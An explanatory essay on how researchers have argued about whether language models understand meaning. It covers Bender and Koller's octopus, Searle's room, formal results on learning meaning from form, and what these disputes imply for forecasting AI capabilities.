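# How experts changed their minds about whether language models understand, and what this says about forecasting AI

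## The question, and the different things "understand" can mean

A language model is a program that learns to predict pieces of text from the text around them. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, is the best-known product built on one. Since about 2018, when such programs began to do well on reading tests, linguists, philosophers and computer scientists have disagreed over whether they can understand the text they handle. *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models* (Mitchell and Krakauer, 2022) reports that before then, AI researchers generally agreed that their systems did not understand data the way people do. Language models changed some of these researchers' minds, while others kept their position.

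The episode is a useful test of expert judgment about AI, because researchers published many of their strong intuitions about language models and then watched the models improve very fast. If many of those intuitions turned out to be wrong, that is some reason to discount experts' current confidence about what AI will never do. But a researcher who says "I was wrong about understanding" could be withdrawing any of several claims, only some of which were forecasts.

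### What a language model is

Language models are trained on terabytes of text from large parts of the web and collections of books. Software cuts the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, which combines many simple calculations using billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. It receives a stretch of text and gives a probability for every token that might come next or, in some designs, for a token hidden in the middle. The training program then computes a penalty of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. The penalty is about 0.69 for a probability of 0.5 and about 4.6 for a probability of 0.01. The program shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have lowered the penalty, then moves on to the next stretch. No one programs in what a noun is or where France is. To write text, the finished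 model predicts a token, adds it to the input and predicts again.

A text-only model learns from text, with no images, sensors or actions. A multimodal model also learns from images, sound or other data, such as pictures of strawberries paired with the word "strawberry". Instruction tuning is further training that teaches a model to follow requests, often using human ratings of its answers. GPT-4 is both multimodal and instruction-tuned.

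These differences matter because many arguments cover only one type. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), the best-known sceptical paper on natural language understanding (NLU), defines a language model as a system trained only to predict strings. ChatGPT falls outside that definition because it was also trained using human ratings, which carry some information about what the raters wanted. *Machine understanding* (Chen, Grimm and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes "Do language models understand language?", which is about a whole class of systems, from "Does GPT-4 understand English?", which is about one trained system. An expert who said no to the first in 2020 and yes to the second in 2023 may not have changed their mind.

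### Four senses of "understand"

Understanding a remark can mean working out what the speaker wants to get across, which is how Bender and Koller use the word. They call the observable side of language its form (marks, pixels, bytes, movements of the mouth) and the speaker's purpose the communicative intent. They define meaning as a relation *M* ⊆ *E* × *I*, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) that match an expression *e* with an intent *i* it can evoke, and understanding as getting from *e* to *i*. A dictionary is often not enough for this. In an example they take from the psychologist Herbert Clark, a photographer asks someone to "do a Napoleon" for the camera, and the listener has to work out that the photographer wants a hand tucked inside the coat.

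Other writers are concerned with reference, the link between a word and the thing it names. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) imagine a picnic at which ants happen to trace the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" in the sand. Luke, a friend who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. Luke has said something false about Peano, since it was Gödel who proved this, but the ants have said nothing about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's output is more like the text message or the pattern in the sand.

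Engineers mostly use a plainer standard, which is whether the system uses language correctly, including in situations that are new to it. *Understanding Understanding* (2024) turns this into a definition. A domain is a set of questions, and an agent understands the domain if it can answer them satisfactorily. Since the set is usually huge or infinite, a tester can only sample from it, and the paper uses probability bounds to study how large the sample has to be.

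The clause about new situations matters, as two imaginary programs from Chen and colleagues show. Both predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP holds a table of real measurements and gets 83% of a test right. EQUATION computes *d* = ½*gt*², ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. Someone who equates understanding with the test score will prefer LOOK-UP, while someone who cares about what is inside the program will prefer EQUATION. But only EQUATION can answer a question about a time that is missing from the table. A single score on familiar questions can therefore rank two systems in the wrong order, even for someone who cares only about performance.

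Understanding can also mean conscious comprehension. Mitchell and Krakauer give the example of the word "tickle", which a model can use correctly without ever having felt the sensation. *Do Zombies Understand?* (2024) considers the philosophers' zombie, an imaginary being that behaves exactly like a person but has no inner experience. Anyone who denies that the zombie understands is treating consciousness as a requirement for understanding. On that definition, no behavioural test can settle whether a model understands, because the zombie would pass every such test.

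The sentence about Peano shows how these senses differ. Suppose a model gives that sentence when asked who proved that arithmetic is incomplete. The answer is wrong, so the model fails the standard of correct use. It may still succeed on reference. If Mandelkern and Linzen are right that a word's history in a community can fix what it names, then the model's "Peano" refers to Peano, just as Luke's does. (They think this is plausible but do not claim to have proved it.) If the model instead answers "Gödel", it meets the standard of correct use, but the dispute over reference remains unresolved. Neither answer is evidence of conscious comprehension.

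### Two arguments from before language models

In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle, who knew no Chinese, imagined himself locked in a room with Chinese writing and a set of English rules for matching the symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in questions, and by following the rules he produces answers that look like a native speaker's. He argued that he would still understand no Chinese, and that neither would a computer running the same program, since it has nothing he lacks. Some critics replied that the whole system of man, rules and paper understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise all of it and still not know a word. Others proposed putting the computer in a robot with a camera, and he answered that the camera's signals would reach the room as more symbols. He concluded that running a program is never enough by itself for understanding.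 The argument assumes from the start that the room's answers are flawless, so no computer's performance, however good, can count as evidence against it.

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, the psychologist Harnad (1990) asked how anyone could learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more unknown symbols. The symbol grounding problem is how symbols could get their meaning from something other than more symbols. Harnad sketched a solution in which the simplest words name categories that a system can pick out through its senses, such as horses, and other words are combinations of these. As *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) points out, Harnad was criticizing only rule-based symbol systems and thought the problem solvable, while Searle's argument applies to neural networks as well. So making a model multimodal, for example by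 adding a camera, could help on Harnad's account but not on Searle's.

People in this debate may also be prone to the ELIZA effect, the tendency to believe a machine understands when it shows even slight signs of humanlike language. The effect is named after a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s.

### Three kinds of claim

Searle concludes that no system of a given kind could ever understand, which is an in-principle claim. Bender and Koller also make an in-principle claim, that no program could learn meaning from form alone, and illustrate it with an octopus that taps a telegraph cable. The opposite view, that some text-only model could understand, is an in-principle claim too. Benchmark scores have little direct bearing on either view, because the disagreement is about what a program or a body of text can provide at all.

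A capability prediction is a claim that models will or will not be able to do a stated task, which anyone can check later. Bender and Koller also make one in the same paper. They write that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test" because it cannot connect its utterances to the world. This prediction is loose, since a defender can always say that a test the model passed was not sensitive enough.

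Some disagreements are about how to use the word "understand". van Dijk, Kouwenhoven and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models*, point out that nobody observes understanding directly, even in other people. People attribute it to one another because doing so helps them predict behaviour without tracing the mechanism. On this view, whether to say that a model "understands" depends partly on whether the word helps us predict what the model will do. Searle's critics had told him something similar, that whether *x* understands *y* is often a matter for decision. He agreed, but said this did not affect his argument because he needed only clear cases, such as that he understood English and his adding machine understood nothing.

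A researcher can give up one of these claims and keep the others. For example, a linguist in 2020 might have held that text alone cannot teach meaning, and also expected models to keep failing simple questions about everyday physics. If a later model answers those questions, she can drop the prediction and keep the principle. A colleague might start saying that the chatbot "understood" a request because avoiding the word has become a nuisance, without changing his mind about what the chatbot can do. Of the two, only the linguist made a forecast that failed. Her view about meaning counts against her as a forecaster only to the extent that it led her to that forecast.

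Published statements rarely keep these questions separate. Mitchell and Krakauer ask whether talk of understanding in these systems is a category error, which is a question of principle. They also ask whether the models build anything like human concepts, which is a question for experiment. Their third question, largely about words, is whether it would still make sense to call statistical correlations on this scale "spurious" if they came to do everything that human understanding does.

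### The models, from 2018 to 2026

Opinions about language models make sense only beside the models that existed when people formed them.

| Date | Model | Something it could newly do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | Come close to human scores on a test of everyday arguments, after some extra training for the task |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Continue an opening sentence with several paragraphs of fluent text on the same subject |
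| Mid-2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | Pick up a new task from a few examples in its input, with no retraining |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Hold a conversation with any member of the public, with follow-up questions and corrections |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Score in the top 10% on the American bar exam |
| From September 2024 | Reasoning models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 | Work through hard competition mathematics in a long chain of written steps before answering |
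| Late 2026 | Leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI | Find proofs of famous open problems in mathematics |

The early entries need careful interpretation. BERT's test asked which of two statements was consistent with an argument. According to Mitchell and Krakauer, a research group found that words such as "not" helped give the answer away. When the group altered the questions so that this cue no longer worked, BERT's performance dropped to roughly that of random guessing. Larger models may exploit subtler cues that nobody has noticed. GPT-4's exam result raises a different doubt. Chen and colleagues observe that a law student who scores high normally also has experience and general ability that the exam does not measure directly, but a model with a high score may not.

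Neither giveaway cues of this sort nor contamination, the presence of a test's questions or answers in the training data, can explain a proof that nobody had found before. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had discovered with Claude, the company's language model. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the distribution of the prime numbers. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) explains that mathematicians had been trying to prove it for more than 160 years. The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard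 statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. On the day of the release Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University also announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) describes their solution as stronger than the one OpenAI had released in September.

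If understanding means correct use in new situations, this is about as strong as evidence gets, and it refutes any prediction that language models would have no part in original mathematics. It is much weaker evidence against Searle's argument. Lean's checkers manipulate symbols by rule, as the man in the room does, and a proof can pass their checks before any person understands it. Alpöge published no readable paper because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, and Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that the checks do not explain the proof. Claude also did not do the work alone, since Alpöge had guided it for months. By contrast, OpenAI had released 377 mathematical results in October, most of which came from a single prompt.

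## The argument that text alone cannot teach meaning

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, kept running into people on Twitter who insisted that language models understand. Alexander Koller, a computational linguist at Saarland University, suggested settling the argument with a peer-reviewed version of her case, and together they wrote *Climbing towards NLU*. In an oral history of the field, Bender told Quanta Magazine (2025) that the paper had not settled the argument.

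Bender and Koller were objecting most immediately to the way people described language models. BERT's developers had written about training "a model that understands sentence relationships", and other researchers and journalists had used similar words. Bender and Koller called such statements "gross overclaims" if the writers meant human-like understanding. They did not think the models were useless, and accepted that they might become important parts of a future system that does understand.

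### Two relations and a missing signal

Besides the relation *M* between expressions and communicative intents, Bender and Koller define a relation *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*, which pairs each expression with its conventional meaning *s*, the part that stays the same in every use. An expression's conventional meaning often differs from what the speaker intends to communicate. In "Never ask two China trips to the same party", "China trip" conventionally means a journey, but the speaker is talking about a person who has just come back from one.

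Communication uses both relations. A speaker starts with an intent *i* and picks an expression *e* whose conventional meaning *s* suits it. The listener gets *s* from *e*, then uses the situation and a guess about the speaker's state of mind to work out *i*. Both *s* and *i* connect to something outside language. An intent may concern a window someone wants open, and a conventional meaning needs an interpretation, such as a way of testing whether a sentence is true. Bender and Koller regard a diagram of who did what to whom in a sentence as a deeper kind of syntax, so it does not count as an interpretation.

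The argument is that a language model's training data contains only members of *E*, while *M* and *C* link those expressions to things outside the data. The data therefore gives too little signal to learn either relation, and more text does not help because it also contains only expressions. The conclusion is that a system trained only on form cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller also cite research on children. Dutch children who chose to watch German television did not learn German from it. Infants learning English picked up Mandarin sound distinctions from brief sessions with a Mandarin speaker, but not from television or radio. Toddlers learned the name of an object from someone who was attending to it with them, but not from someone speaking behind a screen. These findings are good evidence against the view that children learn language just by listening, but weaker evidence about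 machines. Television supplies pictures along with speech, so if machines needed what children need, adding pictures would not be enough for them either. Yet Bender and Koller accept that a model could conceivably learn meaning from text combined with other data, to the extent that the data reflects what speakers intend.

### The octopus

Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate uninhabited islands. They exchange messages using telegraphs that earlier visitors left behind, joined by an underwater cable. O, a hyper-intelligent octopus who cannot visit or see either island, taps the cable. He stands for a language model with unlimited data and ability. O knows no English but is very good at detecting statistical patterns, and over time he learns to predict B's replies very accurately. He also notices that some words appear in similar contexts and may guess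 that they are roughly interchangeable. But he has never seen the things A and B discuss, so he could not pick out a coconut from a row of objects.

One day O feels lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A as if he were B. At first A sends small talk. In an example from Bender's lecture slides (2024), a remark about a pretty sunset gets the reply that it brings lava lamps to mind. Bender and Koller think O might well keep this up, because such talk is mainly social and a reply only has to be coherent. So they concede from the start that a system with no grasp of meaning could be a fluent chatbot.

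Next A invents a coconut catapult, sends B detailed instructions and asks how building it went. O does not know what "rope" and "coconut" refer to, so he cannot build one. He may notice that the message resembles earlier ones about mangos and nails, to which B often answered "Cool idea, great job!", and send the same reply. A may well be satisfied. Bender and Koller argue that A supplies the meaning herself because she assumes that an English sentence comes from someone trying to communicate something, which is an example of the ELIZA effect.

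Finally an angry bear chases A. She grabs some sticks and asks B how to turn them into a weapon. Solving this, Bender and Koller write, takes an accurate mapping between words and real things, as well as reasoning and creative thinking. O has no such mapping, so A would find him out, if the bear did not eat her first. (In their appendices, GPT-2 gives useless advice about a bear and cannot add three and five.)

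### Where the principle becomes a prediction

Until the bear arrives, the argument does not depend on how well O performs, since he lacks *M* whether or not A is happy with his replies. With the bear, Bender and Koller predict that O's use of language "will eventually diverge" from that of someone who can connect words to the world, which A could observe. Searle made no such prediction about the man in his room, who answers perfectly.

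The prediction that O would fail to help A assumes that the messages O has studied contain too little information about the physical world, which does not follow from the definition of meaning. A needs only text from O, such as an instruction to sharpen the longest stick and brace it against the ground. To write that, O has to know which sequences of words describe a weapon that would work, but he does not have to recognise a stick by sight. He has had unlimited time to study people writing about sticks, rope and animals, and their messages may or may not contain enough information for him to learn this.

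Bender and Koller defend the premise near the end of their paper. They argue that people constantly form new intents about their changing lives, so O would have to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies. This would be decisive if O could only memorise, but a rule can cover infinitely many cases, as the formula for falling objects does, and Bender and Koller had already allowed O to generalise from one word to similar ones. Their prediction therefore depends on a guess about how far a learner can generalise from text, which nobody knew in 2020. A reader could accept every definition in the paper and still guess differently.

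### Code without inputs or outputs

A second thought experiment replaces English with Java, a programming language. The meaning of a program is exact: it is the function that maps inputs to outputs, and what the programmer had in mind hardly matters. Bender and Koller imagine a language model trained on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work. The model is given no compiler, compiled code, or sample inputs and outputs. Someone then asks it to run a program and give the result.

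In a companion example, a model trains on English text and, separately, on a large set of unlabelled photographs. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Bender and Koller call both tests "ridiculous" and unfair. They argue that the tests are unfair because the training data lacks whatever links code to its behaviour, or words to pictures.

Real code on GitHub does not fit the description, however, because it contains unit tests, short pieces of code that check whether a program gives the right result. A programmer might test a squaring function with the line `assertEquals(square(7), 49)`. Someone pointed this out to Bender and Koller before publication, and they reply in the paper. They grant that a learner could conceivably get the meaning of Java from such lines, but only if its developer had equipped it to identify and interpret them. In that case, they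 say, the learner has partial grounding as well as form.

Julian Michael, then a doctoral student at Bender's university, took up this reply in a blog post, *To Dissect an Octopus* (Michael, 2020). He argues that nobody has to equip the model with anything, because the unit tests are already part of its training task. Suppose the model has read the line as far as the comma and must predict what comes next. If it spreads its probability evenly over a hundred numbers, the penalty −log *p* is about 4.6. If it has worked out what the function does and gives 49 a probability of 0.99, the penalty is about 0.01. Ordinary training thus rewards the model for running code wherever a test appears. Michael also points to less obvious clues, such as that a number used to look up an item in a list almost always falls within the list's length.

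He also sees a limit, because programmers choose which cases to test. If they choose with a systematic bias, a learner that only observes may be unable to separate their habits from the rules of Java. Bender and Koller's reply still has a problem. If unit tests count as grounding, the real code on GitHub is not pure form, and the thought experiment is about a collection of code that nobody trains on.

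### Whether the conclusion follows from the definition

Bender has called it a category error to attribute meaning to a system trained only on form. On this reading, her conclusion is nearly true by definition, since meaning is a link to something outside language and the system has had access only to language. Part of the claim is certainly trivial. As Michael notes, nobody can show a text-only model a picture, so it cannot point to the coconut.

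The stronger claim, that a learner cannot infer what its data leaves out, does not follow. Statisticians often infer things they never observe. In a hidden Markov model, for example, each visible symbol comes from an unseen state, and the states follow one another with fixed probabilities. A program given only the symbols can sometimes recover the whole system of states. It then lacks only a key matching the recovered states to the real ones, and the key may be far shorter than the system. Michael cautions that the kind of structure to look for is built into the program from the start, which is a big advantage.

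Michael makes the same point with colours. Suppose O has learned from the cable where every colour word lies on the scales from light to dark, warm to cool and saturated to washed out, but not what any of those terms mean. O then climbs ashore, where A shows him an example of each end of each scale. O can now use "lavender" correctly without ever having seen anyone apply it to an object. Michael asks when O learned what the word means, and the only answer he can accept is "partly underwater, and partly on land."

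Bender had said something close to this in an online chat at the conference where she and Koller presented their paper. She wrote that language has a great deal of structure, so a learner that gets "a toe hold somewhere" can in principle combine it with that structure to get a long way. Michael adds that she may not have meant all the way to understanding. If both sides accept this, they disagree mainly about how large the toehold has to be. Michael thinks it could plausibly be quite small, perhaps no more than a general tendency built into the learner.

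*Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus* (Guerzhoy, 2024), a set of teaching materials for undergraduates, goes further. It compares O to the early astronomers, who did not know why the lights in the sky moved as they did but eventually found the right theory, partly by preferring simpler explanations. Guerzhoy sees no clear reason why O could not do the same with the messages on the cable. The comparison counts against the claim that observation without interaction can never reveal a hidden mechanism. It is less relevant to a learner with no prior understanding to build on, because the astronomers already knew what movement was.

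### Illustration or test

Readers in 2020 disagreed about the purpose of the octopus story. Some asked whether B might never have heard of bears, or whether people are also sometimes vague and unhelpful. Michael replies that such questions miss the story's purpose, which is to illustrate what B has and O lacks. He says O's failure follows from the thesis and was never meant to prove it.

Bender said much the same in the chat. She wrote that the story was there to show "what is missing in O's (and thus modern LM's) input", and that whether O could fool A was not really the point. Koller, by contrast, agreed with a participant, Monojit Choudhury, who had summarised the thesis as saying that some test will always distinguish a form-based system from one that understands. Koller added that "unrestricted communication will eventually expose" a learner of this kind. His version is a forecast, whereas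 Bender's is compatible with any performance by a language model. The published paper supports both, so someone who accepted it in 2020 may or may not have been making a prediction.

Koller named neither a test nor a date, so even his forecast is as hard to refute as the paper's remark about "a sufficiently sensitive test". Michael recalls a 2015 panel on the Winograd Schema Challenge, a set of questions designed to require common sense. Someone asked Leora Morgenstern, who helped propose it, what to conclude if a statistical system passed. "Then the WSC is not the test we thought it was," she said. She turned out to be right. Researchers found cues that made the questions easier than intended, and by 2020 systems were scoring above 90% while failing other tests of understanding. But as Michael says, no evidence can change the mind of someone who always answers this way.

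Bender and Koller come close to naming a result that would count against their view when they discuss translation. Some programs learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, with no examples of translations. They write that if these programs became as accurate as those that learn from human translations, this would seem to contradict their conclusion. But they add that such a result could instead mean that accurate translation does not require understanding. That may be correct, but then the one result they name as a threat to their view might not count against it.

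A model's failures can mislead as well. Allyson Ettinger gave BERT the sentence "A robin is not a ___", and its top guesses were "robin" and "bird". These answers don't necessarily show that BERT was ignorant of the word "not", because its training rewarded it for guessing what people write, which is a poor guide to what is true. People mention black sheep, for example, because most sheep are white. Michael argues that even a model that had reproduced a human being atom for atom would fail a test of whether the text it predicts is true. On this view, GPT-2's absurd advice about bears shows little about what GPT-2 had learned, because nobody had found a way to ask it for good advice. A failed test may therefore reflect how the tester asked the question, which is a reason for caution about predictions based on current failures.

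### How much "form" covers

Ordinary text is full of assertions, questions followed by answers, and long posts followed by summaries. Bender and Koller recognise that some of this complicates the idea of pure form. They exempt models trained on reading comprehension tests from their argument, because pairing a question with an answer marks a relation of meaning between two texts. They also discuss "tl;dr" (too long; didn't read), which internet users write before a summary. When someone adds it to the end of an article, a language model may produce a summary. They suggest one could say either that the model finds summaries reliably without understanding the article, or that using "tl;dr" as a signal for a summary gives the model something beyond pure form.

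The second option creates a serious problem for the argument. Question-and-answer pages and posts with summaries were on the web long before anyone assembled them into a test. If they carry more than form, the argument does not cover models trained on the web. If they are only form, the argument does cover such models, but its proponents must then explain why the models cannot learn about meaning from the same patterns that a specially prepared dataset provides. Researchers later tried to prove how much a learner could extract from assertions.

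Michael also points out a difficulty for the other side. A model trained on the web may seem to store facts, but what it stores could equally be described as claims from encyclopedias, common beliefs, American school lessons or news reports. These overlap heavily but sometimes disagree, and nothing in the training identifies which are true. A user who wants facts has to bring their own standard of truth. For this reason, Michael ends up closer to Bender and Koller than his criticisms suggest. He concluded in 2020 that there was no reason to think language models contained concepts such as truth and belief "in useful or recognizable form". Five years later, in the interviews for Quanta Magazine, he called his post a "takedown" and said he had been "eviscerating" the paper between the lines. That recollection places him further from the sceptics than his words in 2020 do.

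In replying to objections, Bender and Koller also concede that a model's internal representations capture some aspects of meaning, such as which words are similar, and that BERT has "probably learned something about meaning". They think this reflects meaning only incompletely, as syntax does. In their view, the representations are not conventional meanings, because they lack interpretations, and are not intents, because nobody could build a coconut catapult from them.

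Bender later restated the argument without the octopus. In a post reproduced in *An AI thought experiment by Emily Bender*, she asks readers who know no Thai to imagine themselves in the National Library of Thailand with unlimited time, nobody to talk to, and every book except those with illustrations or non-Thai writing. She asks whether they could learn to understand written Thai. Bjarnason (2023), in *Thought experiment in the National Library of Thailand*, picks out her central sentence, which says that the system's only knowledge is "knowledge of distribution of linguistic form". In her slides, Bender (2026) still draws the same lesson from the octopus.

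The library thought experiment removes the most obvious clues to meaning, so it is a cleaner case than GitHub. But readers have to judge it by imagining their own efforts. Most people would expect to fail, but a person leafing through books is a poor stand-in for a program that adjusts billions of parameters to predict every word in them.

### Stochastic parrots

The claim reached a much larger public through a paper mostly about other things. Timnit Gebru, then an AI ethics researcher at Google, saw colleagues pushing for ever bigger language models and asked Bender if she knew of any papers on the possible downsides. They wrote one with two others. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021) discuss the energy used in training, the prejudices in text from the web, and datasets too large to document. The argument about form and meaning helps explain why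 they think fluent output is dangerous. Readers cannot help treating it as if someone meant it, although nobody is accountable for its truth.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, without reference to meaning. It calls such a system a stochastic parrot, where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

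The 2021 paper also goes beyond the 2020 claim by stating that a model's text is not grounded in communicative intent, in "any model of the world", or in any model of the reader's state of mind. It argues this because the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener. That is a reason to doubt that the model has intents, but it has little bearing on whether predicting text could lead a program to build some internal model of the world, which researchers can investigate by examining the program's internal workings. Bender and colleagues cite experiments on BERT's use of giveaway cues as evidence that no understanding was taking place, but those experiments could not establish how later models would perform.

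A dispute at Google made the paper famous. In *You Are Not a Parrot*, a profile of Bender for *New York* magazine, Weil (2023) reports that the company first approved the paper, then withdrew its approval and told its employees to take their names off. Gebru refused, and lost her job in December 2020. Margaret Mitchell, who appears on the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell", lost hers two months later. Both believe Google was retaliating. The paper hardened existing divisions among language researchers. Kalika Bali of Microsoft Research India told Quanta Magazine that she agreed with some of its points but disliked seeing the whole community line up for or against it.

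Others soon took up the phrase. Four days after the release of ChatGPT, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u." Bender objected that people who say this lower their view of human beings to match what the models can do.

Weil also retold the octopus story in the magazine. In her version, the octopus fails to help with the bear and is "exposed as a fraud". She presents this as a lesson about chatbots such as ChatGPT, but the original argument did not cover ChatGPT, because its training included human ratings. Readers who first met the argument here could reasonably have taken it as a forecast that chatbots would give useless advice in an emergency.

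## Replies from formal semantics and the philosophy of language

Bender and Koller argued mostly from thought experiments, so critics could always imagine the octopus differently. From 2021, a few researchers tried to use proofs instead. They defined precisely what a learner gets from text and what counts as recovering meaning, then worked out whether the text provides enough. Meanwhile, philosophers questioned whether meaning requires the kind of link to the world that Bender and Koller had in mind.

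### What a learner can get from true equations

Unit tests were the weak point of the Java example because they are text that also gives evidence about what code does. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021) asked in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form* how much meaning a learner could acquire from an unlimited supply of such tests.

Merrill and colleagues define an assertion as a query about whether two expressions have the same value in a given context, meaning the text to the left and right of them. The learner can consult an oracle, an imaginary device that returns 1 when ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ = ⟦*e′* | *κ*⟧ and 0 otherwise, where ⟦*e* | *κ*⟧ is the value of expression *e* in context *κ*. Real text contains no oracle. But programmers mostly write tests they expect to pass, so Merrill and colleagues suppose that the frequencies of strings in a large enough collection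 carry similar information.

To emulate the meanings in a language, the learner has to turn each expression into a representation, such as a number. A separate program then takes two representations and a context and determines whether the expressions have the same value in that context. This program cannot query the oracle, so the representations must already contain everything it needs. The same learner also has to succeed for every language in a class, without being told which one it has been given.

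Whether this is possible depends on strong transparency. A language is strongly transparent if each expression has the same value everywhere it can occur. Sums of whole numbers qualify, since 2+6 equals 8 in any longer sum. Most code does not, because `x` may be 2 in one program and 5 in another. English doesn't qualify either, because the same pronoun can refer to different things in different sentences.

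Merrill and colleagues prove that a learner can always emulate a strongly transparent language. In a simple example of their method, the language has only the numerals 1 to 9 and the plus sign, and the learner knows nothing about numbers. It sees true equations such as 1+1 = 2, 1+2 = 3, 2+2 = 4 and 3+1 = 4, and it counts any equation missing from its unlimited data as false. It lists all expressions in a fixed order, shortest first, so that the list begins 1, 2, 3, 4. To represent 2+2, it goes down the list until it finds an expression equal to 2+2. The first match is the fourth entry, so it represents 2+2 by the number four. The search for 3+1 also stops at the fourth entry, while the search for 1+2 stops at the third, so the learner has sorted the three expressions correctly by value. The search always ends, because in the worst case it reaches the expression itself.

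The method would produce the same groups if someone replaced every numeral with an unfamiliar symbol. The learner would know which strings have the same value without knowing that any of them gives the number of coconuts in a pile. Merrill and colleagues require only that representations preserve which strings have the same value. They accept that if meaning is reference to objects in the world, a system with no access to the world lacks it in a direct sense.

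### A hidden number

Emulation can become impossible when the value of an expression depends on its context. To show this, Merrill and colleagues build a family of tiny languages based on Python. Each language has a constant M, which may be any whole number or infinity, and no program reveals it. A program defines a function, `leq()`, that checks whether some number *n* is less than M, and then prints the result. The learner must tell, for every *n*, whether `leq()` has the same value as `True`.

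Suppose M is infinite and the learner tries every *n* up to 1,000. The oracle answers "same" each time. But it would have given the same answers if M were 1,001, so the learner ends up with the same representations in both languages. At *n* = 5,000, `leq()` is true in one language and false in the other, so the learner must be wrong about one of them. Trying more numbers does not help, because M could always be one more than the largest number tried. No program can solve the problem with a finite number of queries, and in this sense emulation is uncomputable.

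Merrill and colleagues conclude that text-only models "appear to be fundamentally limited" in their ability to understand, but this goes further than their proof supports. A person who saw only these assertions could not work out M either. The paper compares M to a cryptographic key that lets anyone who has it run all the programs. The difficulty therefore comes from the evidence, and any learner would face it.

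It also depends on requiring perfection over an infinite range. Merrill and colleagues note in a footnote that if *n* has a maximum, the learner can find what it needs by repeatedly halving the range, which takes about 20 queries for a maximum of a million. They acknowledge that their definition allows no errors, although people make mistakes in a language they understand. They also say they have proved nothing about natural languages, though they expect English to be harder than code. A forecaster in 2021 could have learned very little from either theorem about what the next language model would fail at.

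### Entailment and the habits of speakers

A year later William Merrill, the lead researcher on those theorems, and different colleagues reached a more hopeful result about entailment in *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022). One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is true, as "John has two cats" entails "John has a cat". Some philosophers and linguists think that being able to judge entailments is a large part of knowing what sentences mean, or even all of it.

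The proof uses the fact that people write for a purpose. Someone who has just written "I have two cats" is unlikely to add "I don't have a cat", which contradicts it, or "I have a cat", which adds nothing. "One is orange" is a much more natural continuation. How often sentences occur together therefore depends partly on what they mean.

In the simplest version, speakers choose at random, with equal probability, among the sentences they believe. Let *p*(*xy*) be the probability that a speaker says *x* and then *y*. Merrill and colleagues prove that *x* entails *y* exactly when *p*(*xy*) = *p*(*xx*).

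A small example shows why. Suppose John is equally likely to have zero, one or two cats, and the only available sentences are "He has none", "He has at least one" and "He has at least two". If he has two cats, two of the sentences are true, and a speaker picks each half the time. The probability of hearing "at least two" and then "at least one" is therefore 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12. The probability of hearing "at least two" twice is also 1/12, so "at least two" entails "at least one". The probability of hearing "at least one" and then "at least two" is 1/12 as well, but the probability of hearing "at least one" twice is 1/3 + 1/12 = 5/12, because "at least one" is the only true sentence when John has exactly one cat. These probabilities differ, so "at least one" does not entail "at least two". Someone with only the frequencies could work this out without knowing what a cat is.

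Real speakers do not choose true sentences at random, so the main theorem assumes something closer to the principles of the philosopher Paul Grice, who held that people try to be informative without saying more than they need to. The probability that such a speaker adds *y* after *x* rises with the information *y* adds and falls with its cost, for example its length:

*p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) ∝ exp(*α* *I*(*y* | *x*; *w*) − *c*(*y*))

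Here *w* is what the speaker believes, *I* is the information that *y* adds, *c* is the cost and *α* is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. If $ marks the end of a text, then *x* entails *y* exactly when

*p*(*xy*) / *p*(*x*$) = *p*(*yy*) / *p*(*y*$).

In other words, saying *y* after *x* is as redundant as saying *y* twice. A more general theorem covers any relation of meaning that affects the probability of at least some text. It proves that these probabilities contain information about the relation, but it gives no method for extracting it.

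These theorems concern an ideal model whose probabilities are all exactly right. Merrill and colleagues estimate that someone who counted sentences would need about 10 billion of them to test entailments between four-word sentences, roughly the amount in GPT-3's training data. Ten-word sentences would take about ten million times as many. A language model can estimate the probability of a sentence it has never seen, and very simple models did detect entailment in an artificial language with seven utterances. But Merrill and colleagues doubted that the large models of 2022 would do so in English. The formula depends on the probability that someone says the same sentence twice in a row, and such repetition is so rare that ordinary training does little to make a model's estimate of it accurate.

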